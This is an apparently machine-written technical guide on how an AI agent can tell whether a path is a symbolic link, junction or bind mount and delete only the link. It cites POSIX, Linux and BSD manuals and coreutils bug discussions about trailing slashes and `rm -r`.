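# How an AI agent can check that a path is a link and remove only the link

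## Links, targets and what deletion removes

A link is a file-system entry that leads to another file or directory, called its target. Links let the same data appear in several places without being copied. For instance, a developer might keep a large dataset on an archive disk and put a link to it in every project that uses it. Microsoft's *Symbolic Links* describes the most common kind of link as transparent to users, meaning that it looks like a normal file or directory and that people and programs can work with it in the same way. This is convenient for reading and writing, but it makes deletion risky because a careless command can follow the link and delete the target.

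Suppose that a directory called `project` contains `data`, a link to the directory `/mnt/archive/data`, which holds 1,200 files. The project no longer needs the dataset, so a user asks an AI agent to remove `project/data`. If the agent removes only the link, the 1,200 files stay in the archive. If the command follows the link, it deletes the files, and the link may still be there afterwards. Users of AI coding agents have reported this kind of loss. The user's request is the same in both cases, and the deleting program may well finish without an error in both.

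An agent here is a language model that pursues a task by issuing actions and reading the results. The harness is the program around the model that runs those actions. A shell tool is the action through which the model sends the harness a command line, such as `rm project/data`, and gets back the text that the command prints. The agent works only from text, and the path `project/data` is the same whether `data` is a directory or a link to one.

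### Names, inodes and link counts

A directory on a Unix-like system is a list of entries, each little more than a name and a number. POSIX, the standard for such systems, requires two fields in the basic structure through which programs read an entry: a filename and a file serial number (The Open Group, 2024). That number, usually called the inode number, identifies an inode, which holds the file's metadata and points to its contents.

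According to the Linux manual page *INODE(7)*, an inode records the file's type and permissions, its owner and group, its size, several timestamps, and a link count. The file's name is stored only in the directory entry. Inode numbers are unique only within one file system, so identifying a file requires both the device number and the inode number.

A hard link is a directory entry that leads straight to a file's inode, and the link count is the number of such entries. Microsoft's *Why aren't shortcuts as easy as unix links?* (2007) points out that a regular file is a hard link, so the count includes the file's first name. When a program calls `link` to make another, the system creates a new directory entry for the existing file and raises the link count by one (The Open Group, 2024). The two names then have equal status, and a change made through one shows up under the other because both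 lead to the same inode.

Deletion reverses this through the system call `unlink`, which, according to *unlink(2)*, deletes a name. The system removes the file's contents only when no other name or open handle refers to them. For example, one of the 1,200 files, `/mnt/archive/data/0001.csv`, has a link count of 2 if someone has made a hard link to it at `/mnt/archive/keep/0001.csv`. Unlinking the name in `data` lowers the count to 1 and leaves the contents intact under the name in `keep`. Unlinking that name too lowers the count to 0. If an analysis program still has the file open, the system keeps the contents until the program closes its last handle on the file (a file descriptor, in Unix terms), then releases the space for reuse.

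While the program is still running, the contents may still be accessible. On Linux, the entries in `/proc/pid/fd` refer directly to the files that a process has open, and *symlink(7)*, the manual's overview of links, mentions that users can access unlinked files through them. But most of the archive's 1,200 files will have only one name and no program holding them open, so deleting that name means losing the contents. Some of the bytes may stay on the disk until something overwrites them, though no path will lead to them.

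Unlinking changes a directory, so it usually depends on write access to that directory. The agent needs write access to `project` to remove the link, and write access to `/mnt/archive/data` to remove the files. The wrong command would not delete the files if the archive were on a read-only file system or the agent's account could not write to it. But agents often run under the user's own account, in which case the archive is probably as writable as the project.

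The two outcomes also differ in how much an interruption helps. The Open Group's *General Concepts* (2024) requires every directory operation to be atomic, meaning it either takes full effect or fails and changes nothing. This guarantee applies to each operation separately. Removing the link is a single operation, but emptying the archive takes 1,200, so a user who stops the command after the 700th has already lost 700 files.

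### Kinds of link

The entry `project/data` cannot be a hard link because its target is a directory, and *symlink(7)* rules out hard links to directories because they could create loops in the directory tree. Hard links also cannot cross file systems, and a directory under `/mnt` is probably on a different file system from the project.

On Linux or macOS, `project/data` must therefore be a symbolic link, or symlink, which is a small file-system object that contains a path. This one contains the 17 characters `/mnt/archive/data`. According to *INODE(7)*, the size of a symbolic link is the length of the path it contains, so this link is 17 bytes, however large the archive grows.

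A symbolic link refers to its target by path rather than by inode. It doesn't add to the target's link count, so it doesn't prevent the target from being deleted, and the target doesn't have to exist. If someone renames `/mnt/archive`, the entry `project/data` stays unchanged but becomes a dangling link, a symbolic link whose target doesn't exist. It is still an entry in `project`, and an agent can still have good reason to remove it.

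Windows also has hard links and symbolic links, and it adds junctions. According to Microsoft's *Hard links and junctions*, a junction on NTFS, the usual Windows file system, links one directory to another on the same computer, even on a different local volume. It cannot link to a single file or a network drive. Windows shortcuts and macOS Finder aliases are features of the desktop programs that serve the same purpose, and people call them links too. In the table below, plain deletion means removing only the named entry, without descending into anything.

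| Kind | What it stores | What interprets it | What plain deletion removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic link (Linux, macOS, Windows) | The path of a file or directory | The file system | The link. The target stays. |
| Hard link (Linux, macOS, Windows) | A name and the number of the file's inode or its Windows equivalent | The file system | One name. The contents go too if it was the last name and no process has the file open. |
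| Junction (Windows) | The path of a local directory, in a reparse point | The file system | The junction. The target directory and its files stay. |
| Shortcut, `.lnk` (Windows) | An ordinary file containing the target's location, a working directory, arguments and an icon | The Windows desktop | The `.lnk` file. The target stays. |
| Finder alias (macOS) | An ordinary file containing a record that identifies the target | Finder, and applications that ask macOS to resolve the alias | The alias file. The target stays. |

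When the file system interprets a link, any program can use it without special code, such as a text editor opening `project/data/0001.csv`. A shortcut works only in software that can read the `.lnk` format. Forensics Wiki's *Lnk* describes it as a metadata file that the Windows Shell interprets, meaning the desktop environment around Windows Explorer, not a command shell such as PowerShell.

The difference is partly historical. Windows 95 ran on the FAT file system, which had neither hard links nor junctions, so shortcuts could not rely on them, as Microsoft explains in its 2007 post. If the target moves, a symbolic link is left pointing to a path that no longer exists, whereas Windows searches for a shortcut's target. Microsoft's *Shell Links* describes how Windows first uses a link-tracking service, then checks the target's original directory for an object with the same creation time and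 attributes, and then searches other directories and local volumes.

Shell commands treat a shortcut or an alias as an ordinary file. Tests for links do not report it as a link, and a recursive deletion does not follow it to its target. If the user had made a desktop shortcut to the archive, the project would contain a small file called `data.lnk`, and no ordinary delete command on that file could affect the 1,200 files. Microsoft confirms that deleting a link file does not affect the object it points to. The danger to an agent's user comes from symbolic links and junctions, which look like directories.

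### How the system walks a path

Whether a command acts on a link or its target depends on how the operating system resolves the path. *path_resolution(7)* describes the procedure for Linux. The system splits the path at its slashes and looks up the components one at a time, each in the directory found by the previous lookup. The first lookup starts in the root directory if the path begins with a slash, and otherwise in the process's current working directory.

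For `project/data/0001.csv` the walk goes like this:

1. The path does not begin with a slash, so the system looks for `project` in the current directory. It finds a directory and moves into it.
2. In `project` it looks for `data` and finds a symbolic link. More of the path is still to come, so the system reads the stored path, `/mnt/archive/data`, and resolves that. The stored path begins with a slash, so this part of the walk starts at the root and goes down through `mnt` and `archive` to the archive's `data` directory.
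3. There it looks up `0001.csv`, the final component.

The Open Group describes the same process as a substitution, in which the system puts the link's contents in front of the rest of the path, giving `/mnt/archive/data/0001.csv`, and resolves the result. If the link held a relative path, such as `../archive/data`, the system would continue from the directory that contains the link, regardless of the user's working directory. A link can point to another link, and so on. Linux stops with an error after 40 symbolic links in a single path, which also stops it from following a loop of links forever.

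Following a link means acting on its target instead of on the link itself. The system almost always follows links in the middle of a path; *symlink(7)* names only one call, `openat2`, that lets a program forbid this. At the end of a path, whether the system follows a link depends on the call. The call `open` normally follows a symbolic link there, so `cat` on a link to a text file prints the text of the target. The calls `rename` and `unlink` act on the link. The POSIX text in *unlink(3p)* states that when the path leads to a symbolic link, `unlink` removes the link and does not affect any file or directory named by the link's contents.

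Windows calls also differ in whether they act on a link or its target, so the choice of call can determine which one a deletion removes. Microsoft's *Symbolic Link Effects on File Systems Functions* lists `CopyFile` as copying the target of a symbolic link and `DeleteFile` as deleting the link itself. A program can also delete a file by opening it with `CreateFile` and asking Windows to delete it on closing. If the path is a symbolic link, this method deletes the target unless the program adds a flag that opens the link itself.

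According to *symlink(7)*, the Linux `rm` command never follows a symbolic link, whether the user names the link on the command line or `rm` finds it inside a directory. This also applies to `rm -r`, so `rm -r project/data`, with no slash at the end, removes only the link and leaves the archive intact.

The 1,200 files are deleted only if something follows the link first. This often happens because `data` is not the final component of the path. For example, a cleanup script might list the contents of `project/data` and then unlink `project/data/0001.csv`, `project/data/0002.csv` and the rest in turn. As specified, each call follows the link in the middle of the path and removes the file at the end. After 1,200 calls, the archive is empty but the link is still there.

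The other cause is a program that follows links while it works through a directory tree. *symlink(7)* calls this a logical walk; a physical walk does not enter directories through links. The standard commands walk physically by default, but some accept an option that changes this. For example, `chown -LR` follows every link it meets and changes the owner of everything beyond it. `rm` has no such option. A deletion routine that an agent writes or takes from a library may still walk logically if it checks whether each entry is a directory but not whether it is a link.

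## Detecting a link on Linux and macOS with lstat, test -L and readlink

A deletion routine that mistakes a link for a directory has usually called `stat()` instead of `lstat()`. On Unix-like systems, both calls return inode metadata for a path. According to the Linux manual's *stat(2)*, they differ only when the path names a symbolic link. `lstat()` then returns information about the link itself, while `stat()` follows the link and returns information about its target.

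### stat() and lstat() side by side

For the link `project/data`, which leads to `/mnt/archive/data`, the two calls give these results:

| | `stat("project/data")` | `lstat("project/data")` |
|---|---|---|
| File type | Directory | Symbolic link |
| Size | The size of the archive's directory | 17 bytes, the length of the stored path |
| Inode number | The archive directory's | The link's own |
| Search permission needed | On the directories leading to the link and those leading to the target | On the directories leading to the link |
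| Result if the target is missing | Fails with the error `ENOENT` | Succeeds, with the same result as before |

`stat()` fails with `ENOENT` both for a dangling link and for a path that doesn't exist, so a program that calls only `stat()` cannot tell them apart. Neither `stat()` nor `lstat()` needs any permission on the file itself, and neither reads or changes the file's contents, so an agent can safely check a path even if it has no access to the file.

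The file type is part of a field called `st_mode`, which also holds the permissions. *INODE(7)* gives `0170000` as the mask for the type bits, where the leading zero marks an octal number. The type is `0120000` for a symbolic link, `0040000` for a directory and `0100000` for a regular file. Suppose that `lstat()` returns an `st_mode` of `0120777` for `project/data`. A bitwise AND with the mask keeps the type bits and clears the others:

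`0120777 & 0170000 = 0120000`

The result is the value for a symbolic link. The remaining `0777` is the permissions, which are normally the same for every link on Linux. On macOS they are usually `0755`, which makes the whole field `0120755`. According to the POSIX Programmer's Manual's *fstatat(3p)*, a link's permission bits are unspecified, so a program should compare only the type bits.

The comparison must test for equality, because the type is a number and not a set of independent flags. The values for a link and a regular file have a bit in common, so `st_mode & 0120000` is nonzero for both. C programs can avoid this mistake with the macro `S_ISLNK`, which applies the mask and compares the result. But the macro is only useful on a result from `lstat()`, because `stat()` follows links and the macro is therefore always false after a successful call to it.

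Some programs use a third call, `fstatat()`, which looks up a relative path from a directory that the program already has open. It follows links by default and behaves like `lstat()` with the flag `AT_SYMLINK_NOFOLLOW`. It is meant to avoid race conditions in which another process changes part of a path while the program is using it, because the lookup is guaranteed to start from the open directory.

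### The shell command stat

Unlike the system call of the same name, the `stat` command describes the link itself by default and follows it only with the `-L` option. Both main versions work this way: the GNU version, which most Linux distributions use, and the BSD version, which macOS uses.

GNU's *14.3 stat* says that `stat` acts on a symbolic link itself unless the user adds `-L`, which GNU's *STAT(1)* (2026), for version 9.11 of the tools, still defines as "follow links". FreeBSD's *STAT(1)* says that the command calls `lstat()` by default and `stat()` with `-L`. An older macOS page, the BSD General Commands Manual's *STAT(1)*, also names `lstat()` as the default.

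On Linux, an agent can print the raw mode and the file type together:

```
$ stat -c '%f %F' project/data
a1ff symbolic link
$ stat -L -c '%f %F' project/data
41ed directory
```

The `%f` code prints `st_mode` in hexadecimal. The first of the four digits gives the file type: `a` for a symbolic link, `4` for a directory and `8` for a regular file. The value `a1ff` equals octal `0120777`. On macOS, `stat -f '%HT%SY' project/data` prints `Symbolic Link -> /mnt/archive/data`.

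An agent that moves between the two systems can misuse `-f`, because the option introduces an output format in BSD `stat` but selects information about the file system containing the file in GNU `stat`, where it also implies `-L`. On Linux, the macOS command above would look for a file named `%HT%SY`, fail to find it, and then describe the archive's file system.

GNU `stat -L` fails on a dangling link because the target doesn't exist. FreeBSD's version falls back on `lstat()` and describes the link itself, so a successful `stat -L` there doesn't prove that the target exists.

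A shell may also replace `stat` with an alias or its own built-in, and GNU recommends running `env stat` to avoid this. In zsh, the default shell on macOS, an optional built-in `stat` follows links unless the user adds `-L`, the opposite of both versions above.

### What test reports for four kinds of path

The simplest check in a shell script is `test -L path`, which can also be written `[ -L path ]`. It is true if the path names a symbolic link, and `-h` does the same thing. The Open Group specifies that `-L` and `-h` do not follow a link in the final component of the path. For every other operator that takes a path, `test` resolves the link and evaluates the target. The manual for CheriBSD, a system derived from FreeBSD, gives the same rule and exceptions.

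Three of those other operators often appear in deletion scripts: `-e` (the path exists), `-d` (it is a directory) and `-f` (it is a regular file). The rule gives these results:

| What the path names | `test -L` | `test -e` | `test -d` | `test -f` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A link to a directory | True | True | True | False |
| A dangling link | True | False | False | False |
| A real directory | False | True | True | False |
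| Nothing (missing path) | False | False | False | False |

Only `-L` distinguishes a link to a directory from a real directory. `test -d project/data` is true even when `project/data` is a link to the archive, so a script that relies on this test and then deletes the files in the directory one at a time empties the archive. Likewise, a link to a regular file gives the same results as the file itself for `-e`, `-d` and `-f`.

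`-e` causes the opposite problem with dangling links. If someone has moved the archive, `test -e project/data` is false even though the link is still in `project`. A cleanup script that checks for existence first will skip the link, and an agent that uses `-e` to confirm a removal may report success when it has removed nothing.

A script can cover all these cases by testing for a link first:

```
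if test -L "$p"; then echo "symbolic link"
elif test -e "$p"; then echo "exists, not a symbolic link"
else echo "missing or inaccessible"
fi
```

The `echo` commands give the agent output to read, because `test` prints nothing and only returns an exit status of 0 for true, 1 for false or a higher number for an error. The last branch includes inaccessible paths because `-L` is also false when the system cannot resolve the path, for example when the account lacks search permission on `project`. Running `stat` on the path then prints the reason.

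The quotation marks around `$p` matter too. If the variable is empty and the script contains `test -L $p`, the shell drops the empty value and runs `test -L`. POSIX defines `test` with a single argument as true whenever that argument is not an empty string, so the check would report a link where there is no path. With the quotation marks, `test` receives an empty path, cannot resolve it and returns false. An unquoted path that contains a space splits into several arguments, and the result is then unspecified.

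A script can check for a dangling link with `test -L "$p" && test ! -e "$p"`. Older scripts often join two conditions inside one `test` with `-a`, but the 2024 edition of POSIX removed that operator because many expressions that used it were ambiguous.

All these checks need the path without a slash at the end, since a trailing slash makes the system follow the link.

### Reading the stored path with readlink

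An agent that has found a link can use `readlink` to see where it leads. The command prints the text stored in the link without following it. For example, `readlink project/data` prints `/mnt/archive/data`. It works on a dangling link because it doesn't check whether the target exists. If the target is itself a link, `readlink` prints the path to that second link, not the final target.

`ls -ld project/data` shows the same text after an arrow, and the line begins with `l` if the path is a link. But a file name can contain the characters ` -> `, which makes it hard to split the line correctly into name and target. The Open Group gives this as its reason for adding `readlink` to the standard in 2024.

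A relative path in a link starts from the link's directory, not the agent's working directory, so an agent can easily misread it. Suppose an agent working in `/home/ana` runs `readlink project/data` and gets `../archive/data`. The link points to `/home/ana/archive/data`, because the path starts from `/home/ana/project`. If the agent runs `ls ../archive/data`, the path starts from `/home/ana` instead and leads to `/home/archive/data`, which is a different directory or doesn't exist. An agent that finds nothing there might wrongly conclude that the link is dangling.

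`readlink` also works as a test, because it fails on anything that is not a symbolic link. POSIX requires it to print an error message and return a nonzero exit status when it fails. However, GNU's `readlink` suppresses most error messages by default, according to *READLINK(1)* (2024), which conflicts with the new standard, according to a GNU bug report. FreeBSD's `readlink` also prints nothing. If the output is empty, an agent should therefore check the exit status, for instance with `readlink project/data || echo "readlink failed"`.

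With the GNU option `-v`, `readlink` prints error messages. They reflect the errors that the Linux manual's *readlink(2)* lists for the underlying system call: `EINVAL` ("Invalid argument") if the path's final component is not a symbolic link, and `ENOENT` ("No such file or directory") if the path doesn't exist.

### Why readlink -f and realpath are unsafe for deletion

With the option `-f`, `readlink` instead follows every link in every component of the path and prints the resulting absolute path. `realpath` does much the same. For `project/data`, both print `/mnt/archive/data`, the same output as plain `readlink`.

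On a real directory, plain `readlink` fails, but `readlink -f` succeeds and prints the directory's absolute path, so success with `-f` doesn't show whether the path is a link. Comparing the output with the original path doesn't show this either, because the two can differ when an earlier component is a link. On macOS, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so `realpath /tmp/project/data` prints a path beginning with `/private/tmp` even when `data` is a real directory.

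An agent should never pass the output of either command to a delete command. For example, `rm -r "$(realpath project/data)"` becomes `rm -r /mnt/archive/data`. That path contains no link, so `rm` deletes the directory and its 1,200 files, and leaves `project/data` as a dangling link.

A dangling link doesn't change this. The Open Group's *realpath* specifies that `-e` treats a missing target as an error, while `-E` accepts a missing final component. In the standard's example, `A/B` is a link to `/tmp/nofile`, which doesn't exist, and `realpath -E A/B` prints `/tmp/nofile`. If the link contains `/tmp/nofile/foo` instead, the command fails because the parent directory is missing too. The output doesn't end in `/B`, the name of the link, in either case.

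Without either option, implementations vary, and the standard advises portable programs to specify one. Collin Funk, a developer of the GNU tools, concluded that `realpath -E` matches both GNU `readlink -f` and GNU `realpath`'s default behaviour. On macOS, `readlink` has not always had `-f`. The older manual page omits it, but a later version, *STAT(1)* in the General Commands Manual, includes it.

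An agent can still use the resolved path to explain a removal to the user. It can run `realpath` to report that the link leads to `/mnt/archive/data`, as long as it uses the original path, `project/data`, for the deletion.

### The same checks in Python and Node

Agents often write a short script instead of using shell commands. In Python and Node (which runs JavaScript outside a browser), `os.stat` and `fs.stat` follow links, like the `stat` system call and unlike the `stat` shell command. `os.lstat` and `fs.lstat` do not follow links.

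| Question | Shell | Python | Node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the path itself a symbolic link? | `test -L "$p"` | `os.path.islink(p)` | `fs.lstatSync(p).isSymbolicLink()` |
| What text does the link contain? | `readlink "$p"` | `os.readlink(p)` | `fs.readlinkSync(p)` |
| Does the path lead to something that exists? | `test -e "$p"` | `os.path.exists(p)` | `fs.existsSync(p)` |
| Where does the path finally lead? (for display only) | `realpath "$p"` | `os.path.realpath(p)` | `fs.realpathSync(p)` |

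In Node, `fs.statSync(p).isSymbolicLink()` is an easy mistake. It returns false without an error for every link with an existing target, because `statSync` follows the link, just as `stat()` does before an `S_ISLNK` check. Python's `os.path.islink` avoids this by calling `os.lstat` internally, but it also returns false if the path is missing or inaccessible. A script that must distinguish these cases can call `os.lstat` directly and handle the exception. Python also has `os.path.lexists`, which returns true for any existing entry, including a dangling link.

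### Hard links, bind mounts and Finder aliases

A false result from `test -L` means only that the system found no symbolic link at the end of the path. The same data can still be available in two places by other means, each of which needs a different check.

`lstat()` reports a hard link to a regular file as a regular file. A link count above 1 shows that the file has another name, and `stat -c %h` prints the count on Linux and `stat -f %l` on macOS. `/mnt/archive/data/0001.csv` has a second name in `keep`, so its count is 2. The command `find /mnt/archive -samefile /mnt/archive/data/0001.csv` lists the names it finds under `/mnt/archive`. The link count test works only for files. A directory's count often exceeds 1 because many file systems include the directory's own `.` entry and the `..` entry of each subdirectory. In FreeBSD's example output, the root directory has a count of 16.

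To check whether two known paths lead to the same file, an agent can run `test path1 -ef path2`. This operator follows symbolic links, so it is also true for a symbolic link and its target, and the agent has to run `test -L` first to detect a symbolic link. Comparing inode numbers alone is less reliable because files on different devices can have the same number. In an example from GNU's manual, `/` and `/usr` on one machine both have inode number 2, but they are different directories, on devices 2050 and 2057. `stat -c '%d:%i'` prints the device and inode numbers.

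On Linux, a bind mount makes a directory appear at a second location without creating a link. After an administrator runs `mount --bind /mnt/archive/data project/data`, `lstat()` reports that `project/data` is a directory, `readlink` fails, and `realpath` leaves the final component unchanged. But recursively removing `project/data` would delete the archive's files. Containers often use bind mounts to give programs access to host directories, so an agent running in a container may well encounter one.

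On Linux, `findmnt --mountpoint project/data` checks whether the path is a mount point by searching the system's table of mounts. If it is, the command prints the mount's source, with the original directory in square brackets if the mount shows only part of a file system. Otherwise it prints nothing and returns a nonzero status. Comparing the device numbers of `project` and `project/data` with `stat -c %d` also reveals a mount from another file system, but not a bind mount within the same one. On macOS, `mount` without arguments lists the current mounts.

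For a Finder alias, `test -L` is false and `test -f` is true. To explain what the file is, an agent on macOS can run `mdls -name kMDItemContentType` followed by the path, which prints `com.apple.alias-file` for an alias.

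## Trailing slashes and links in the middle of a path

A slash at the end of a path can change which object the path refers to. `project/data` refers to the link, while `project/data/` refers to the archive directory that the link points to. For a real directory, both paths refer to the same object, so people and programs add and drop the slash freely.

### The POSIX rule

The current edition of POSIX (2024) says that a path ending in one or more slashes resolves only if the component before them leads to an existing directory, or to one that the call is about to create. It also states explicitly that the system follows symbolic links to reach that directory. The older wording required a component that "names an existing directory", and Mitterer (2022), in *minor error in the pathname resolution*, asked whether a link to a directory would count. Other participants thought the surrounding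 text already settled this, but the standard's editors accepted a clarification.

Smørgrav (2024) asked about the copy command in *cp*, and Geoff Clare, a manager of the standard's bug tracker, answered with the general rule. The system must follow a link unless three conditions all hold: the link is the last component of the path, the path has no trailing slash, and the function acts on links themselves. A trailing slash breaks the second condition, so the system must follow the link even for `lstat` and `unlink`, which normally act on the link itself.

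For `lstat("project/data")` and `lstat("project/data/")` the walk goes like this:

1. In both cases the system goes through `project` to `data` and finds a symbolic link.
2. Without the slash, all three conditions hold. The walk ends, and `lstat` describes the link.
3. With the slash, the system has to arrive at a directory, so it follows the link. The walk ends at the archive, and `lstat` describes that.

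The Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)* also says that a final slash forces the system to resolve the component before it as if more of the path followed.

### What the slash does to a check

If `project/data` is a link to a directory, `lstat` reports a directory for `project/data/`, so `test -L project/data/` is false. Brady (2014) showed this in *bug#19051* with GNU `stat`, which printed "symbolic link" for a link called `b` and "directory" for `b/`. An agent that tests the path with the trailing slash will conclude that it is a real directory, and may then run `rm -r`.

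macOS adds an exception. In *os*, a bug report for the programming language Go, bcmills (2023) tested a link to a link to a directory. On Linux, `lstat("linklink/")` reported the directory, as POSIX requires. On macOS 13 it reported a symbolic link. The inode number in another developer's output belonged to the second link, so macOS had followed one link and stopped. Here a test with the slash is true, but it describes a different link from the one the agent meant to check.

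The agent should therefore strip the trailing slash before the check and use the stripped path for the removal too. Stripping it only for the check is arguably worse than not stripping it, because the agent correctly identifies `project/data` as a link but then passes `project/data/` to the delete command.

This mistake is easy to make in Python because the `pathlib` module drops trailing slashes, which prompted the Python forum discussion *Pathlib*, about preserving them. If `project/data` is a link, `Path("project/data/").is_symlink()` returns `True` because it tests the path without the slash. If the script then builds an `rm -r` command from the original string, the command still includes the slash.

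### What each delete command does

If `project/data` is a symbolic link to the archive, `rm -r project/data/` deletes the archive's files, even though `rm` itself never follows symbolic links. The trailing slash makes the system follow the link while it resolves the path, so `rm` gets a directory and deletes its contents.

Jim Meyering, a maintainer of coreutils (the GNU package that contains `rm`), tested `rm -r` on Linux using a link with a trailing slash (Meyering, 2012, *bug#12339*). The link `s` pointed to the directory `d`, which contained `e/f`. The command `rm -r s/` removed `d/e/f` and `d/e`, then failed to remove `s/` with the error "Not a directory", leaving both the link and the empty directory `d`. In June 2014, a participant in a Haskell mailing-list thread started by Polak (2014, *System.Directory.removeDirectoryRecursive and symlinks*) reported the same result for `rm -rf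 symlink/`.

In the example project, this would delete 1,200 files and print the message `cannot remove 'project/data/': Not a directory`. An agent that reads only the message may think that no files were deleted.

On macOS, the same command also removes the target directory itself. Mitchell (2007) reported to FreeBSD that `rm -r tmp/test2/` had done this and left the link dangling. Apple had told him that its `rm` came from FreeBSD's sources and that FreeBSD worked the same way. In 2008 a FreeBSD developer repeated the test on Solaris, a commercial Unix system. Solaris 10 also deleted the target, while Solaris 8 removed only the link. Blake (2012) attributes the Solaris 8 result to a bug that made the system ignore trailing slashes, so it would even remove a regular file whose path ended in one.

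`rmdir` removes only empty directories, so it cannot delete the archive's files, but its handling of a trailing slash also varies by system. According to Brady (2021), in *[PATCH] rmdir*, Linux does not follow the link in `rmdir symlink/`, whereas FreeBSD and Solaris follow it and remove the target. POSIX requires the `rmdir` call to fail on a symbolic link given without the slash, according to Arch Linux's *rmdir*, a copy of the standard's text.

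In the table, `link` is a symbolic link to a directory. Results with POSIX as their source follow from the 2024 standard and should be the same on Linux, macOS, FreeBSD and Solaris.

| Path | `rm` | `rm -r` | `rmdir` | `unlink` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `link` | Removes the link. POSIX, 2024. | Removes the link. macOS: Mitchell, 2007. Linux and Solaris 10: Blake, 2012. | Fails. POSIX, 2024. | Removes the link. POSIX, 2024. |
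| `link/` | Refuses on all platforms. Brady, 2014. | Linux: empties the target, leaves the directory and the link. Meyering, 2012. macOS, FreeBSD and Solaris 10: deletes the target and its contents, leaves a dangling link. Mitchell, 2007–2008. | Linux: fails. FreeBSD and Solaris: removes the target if it is empty, leaves a dangling link. Brady, 2021. | Fails. POSIX, 2024. |
| `link/.` | Refuses. POSIX, 2024. | Refuses. FreeBSD: Mitchell, 2007. Linux: Meyering, 2012. Solaris: POSIX, 2024. | Fails. Linux and Solaris: Blake, 2012. FreeBSD: POSIX, 2024. | Fails. POSIX, 2024. |
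| `link/*` | Deletes the files in the target. POSIX, 2024. | Deletes the files and subdirectories in the target. POSIX, 2024. | Removes empty subdirectories of the target. POSIX, 2024. | Deletes a file if the pattern matches only that file, otherwise fails. POSIX, 2024. |

In the last row, the shell expands the pattern before the command starts. `rm project/data/*` becomes `rm project/data/0001.csv project/data/0002.csv` and so on, with the link in the middle of every path. By default, the pattern doesn't match names that begin with a dot, so `rm` doesn't delete hidden files.

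`rm -r link/.` fails because `rm` rejects any path whose last component is `.` or `..`. A trailing slash alone does not trigger this rule, even though older editions of POSIX treated a trailing slash as if a dot came after it.

Error messages can be misleading. In the forum thread *[PSA] Working with symbolic links*, a Linux user ran `unlink lnfoobar/` on a link he had just created and got "No such file or directory", which an agent could easily take to mean that the link was already gone.

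### How GNU rm changed

The behavior of `rm -r link/` on Linux has changed several times. Jordan (2003) reported in *fileutils symlink removal problem* that `rm test2/` prompted to delete a file inside the link's target, deleted it, and then failed on the link. Version 4.1 of the package, then called fileutils, had removed only the link. Meyering explained that `rm` used to strip trailing slashes, which POSIX prohibits, and that he had stopped doing this when he rewrote the program for version 4.1.9. Later that year, Jordan found that plain `rm test2/` no longer deleted anything, but `rm -r -i test2/` still prompted to delete the file.

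A change in 2010 accidentally made the command harmless. Meyering traced it by comparing the system calls of coreutils 8.5 and 8.6. Both versions identified the path as a directory and then stripped the slash. Version 8.5 then opened `s` and reached the target. Version 8.6 opened `s` with a flag that forbids following links, so the open failed with "Too many levels of symbolic links". Paul Eggert had added the flag to the shared traversal code to close a race condition. When he ran a test in 2012 on such a link, `/proc/self/cwd/`, the file in the target survived.

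Meyering treated the error message as a bug, since there was only one link. His fix kept the trailing slash, so `rm` again followed the link into the target, and in his test after the change it deleted the target's contents. He decided not to add a test for `rm -r s/` because the result was ["so system-specific"](Meyering).

The newest coreutils release, 9.11, came out in April 2026, and Brady's announcement lists no change to `rm`, `rmdir` or `unlink`, so an agent should assume that `rm -r link/` still empties the target on Linux.

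Some Linux systems will stop using GNU's `rm`. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* (2026) describes replacing GNU's core utilities with a rewrite in the programming language Rust, with the full switch planned for Ubuntu 26.10. A comment under the post quotes Ubuntu as keeping GNU's `rm` in 26.04. The release notes for Rust Coreutils 0.9.0 list new protection in how `rm` parses `.` and `..`, so earlier versions may not have refused every spelling that GNU's `rm` refuses.

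### The dispute over the standard

In 2014 a user made a link `sl` to the root directory, ran `rm sl/`, and asked why `rm` reported the error "Is a directory". Pádraig Brady, a coreutils maintainer, replied that POSIX required this. Blake (2014), in *bug#19051*, disagreed, saying that POSIX requires an attempt to remove the directory and that Linux departs from POSIX on purpose.

Blake soon withdrew his first example, which used plain `rm`. That command calls `unlink`, which POSIX requires to fail on any path with a trailing slash, because only `rmdir` can remove a directory. His point still held for `rm -r b/`, where `b` is a link to `a`. Solaris removes `a` and leaves `b` dangling, while Linux reports an error.

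The maintainers kept the kernel's behaviour mainly because they thought it more sensible. Blake argued that few people want a dangling link, and Meyering had said in 2012 that he was not fully convinced that `rm` should create one. Conforming to POSIX would also have required a wrapper around the system call, which would have slowed `rm`. Gnulib's *rmdir*, a documentation page for the code library that coreutils uses, calls the POSIX result counter-intuitive and lists the difference among the problems Gnulib does not fix. Brady disliked the kernel's inconsistency but agreed not to work around it.

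In 2021 Brady improved the error message instead. Until then, `rm sl/` reported that `sl/` was a directory, and `rmdir sl/` reported that it was not. A CentOS user got both errors in a row in 2018. After Brady's patch, `rmdir` prints `failed to remove 'sl/': Symbolic link not followed`. To decide when to print this, it strips the trailing slashes from the path and then calls `lstat` on the result, which is also the right order for an agent.

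The standard has not changed. In June 2024 Blake asked whether POSIX should accept the Linux behaviour as an alternative, and Clare answered that its maintainers had already decided against it. He added that two Linux systems certified as UNIX, Inspur K-UX and Huawei EulerOS, had changed their handling of trailing slashes to conform. Knowing that a system runs Linux is therefore not enough to tell an agent how it will treat a trailing slash.

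The dispute hardly matters for the 1,200 files, because it concerns whether the system should remove the top directory at the end, after `rm -r` has emptied it. Bruce Evans, a FreeBSD developer, made this point in his reply to Mitchell, remarking of `rm -r` that "it removes everything except the one thing that is easy to recover". Under the POSIX wording of the time, he expected the command to delete the target's contents, fail to remove the directory and keep the link.

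### How slashes get into a path

Tab completion is a common source of trailing slashes. Biggs (2018), in *Very weird problem with handling symbolic links*, ran into the problem when his shell completed the name of a link to a directory and added a slash. An agent may get such a path when a user pastes it into a request or saves it in a script that the agent later runs.

Programs can also add a trailing slash when they join strings. If a script builds a path as `"$dir/$name"`, where `dir` is `project/data` and `name` is empty, the result is `project/data/`. In Python, `os.path.join("project/data", "")` returns the same path.

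Wildcards can also add trailing slashes. The pattern `*/` matches directories and links to directories, and each result keeps its slash. If `project` contains a real directory `build` and the link `data`, then `rm -r */` run inside `project` becomes `rm -r build/ data/`. This empties the archive that `data` links to, even if the user only wanted to clear out the subdirectories of `project`.

### Stripping the slashes

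The following shell code removes every trailing slash but leaves the root directory's path intact:

```
while [ "${#p}" -gt 1 ] && [ "${p%/}" != "$p" ]; do
  p=${p%/}
done
case $p in
  ''|/|.|..|*/.|*/..) echo "stop: this path cannot name a link" ;;
esac
```

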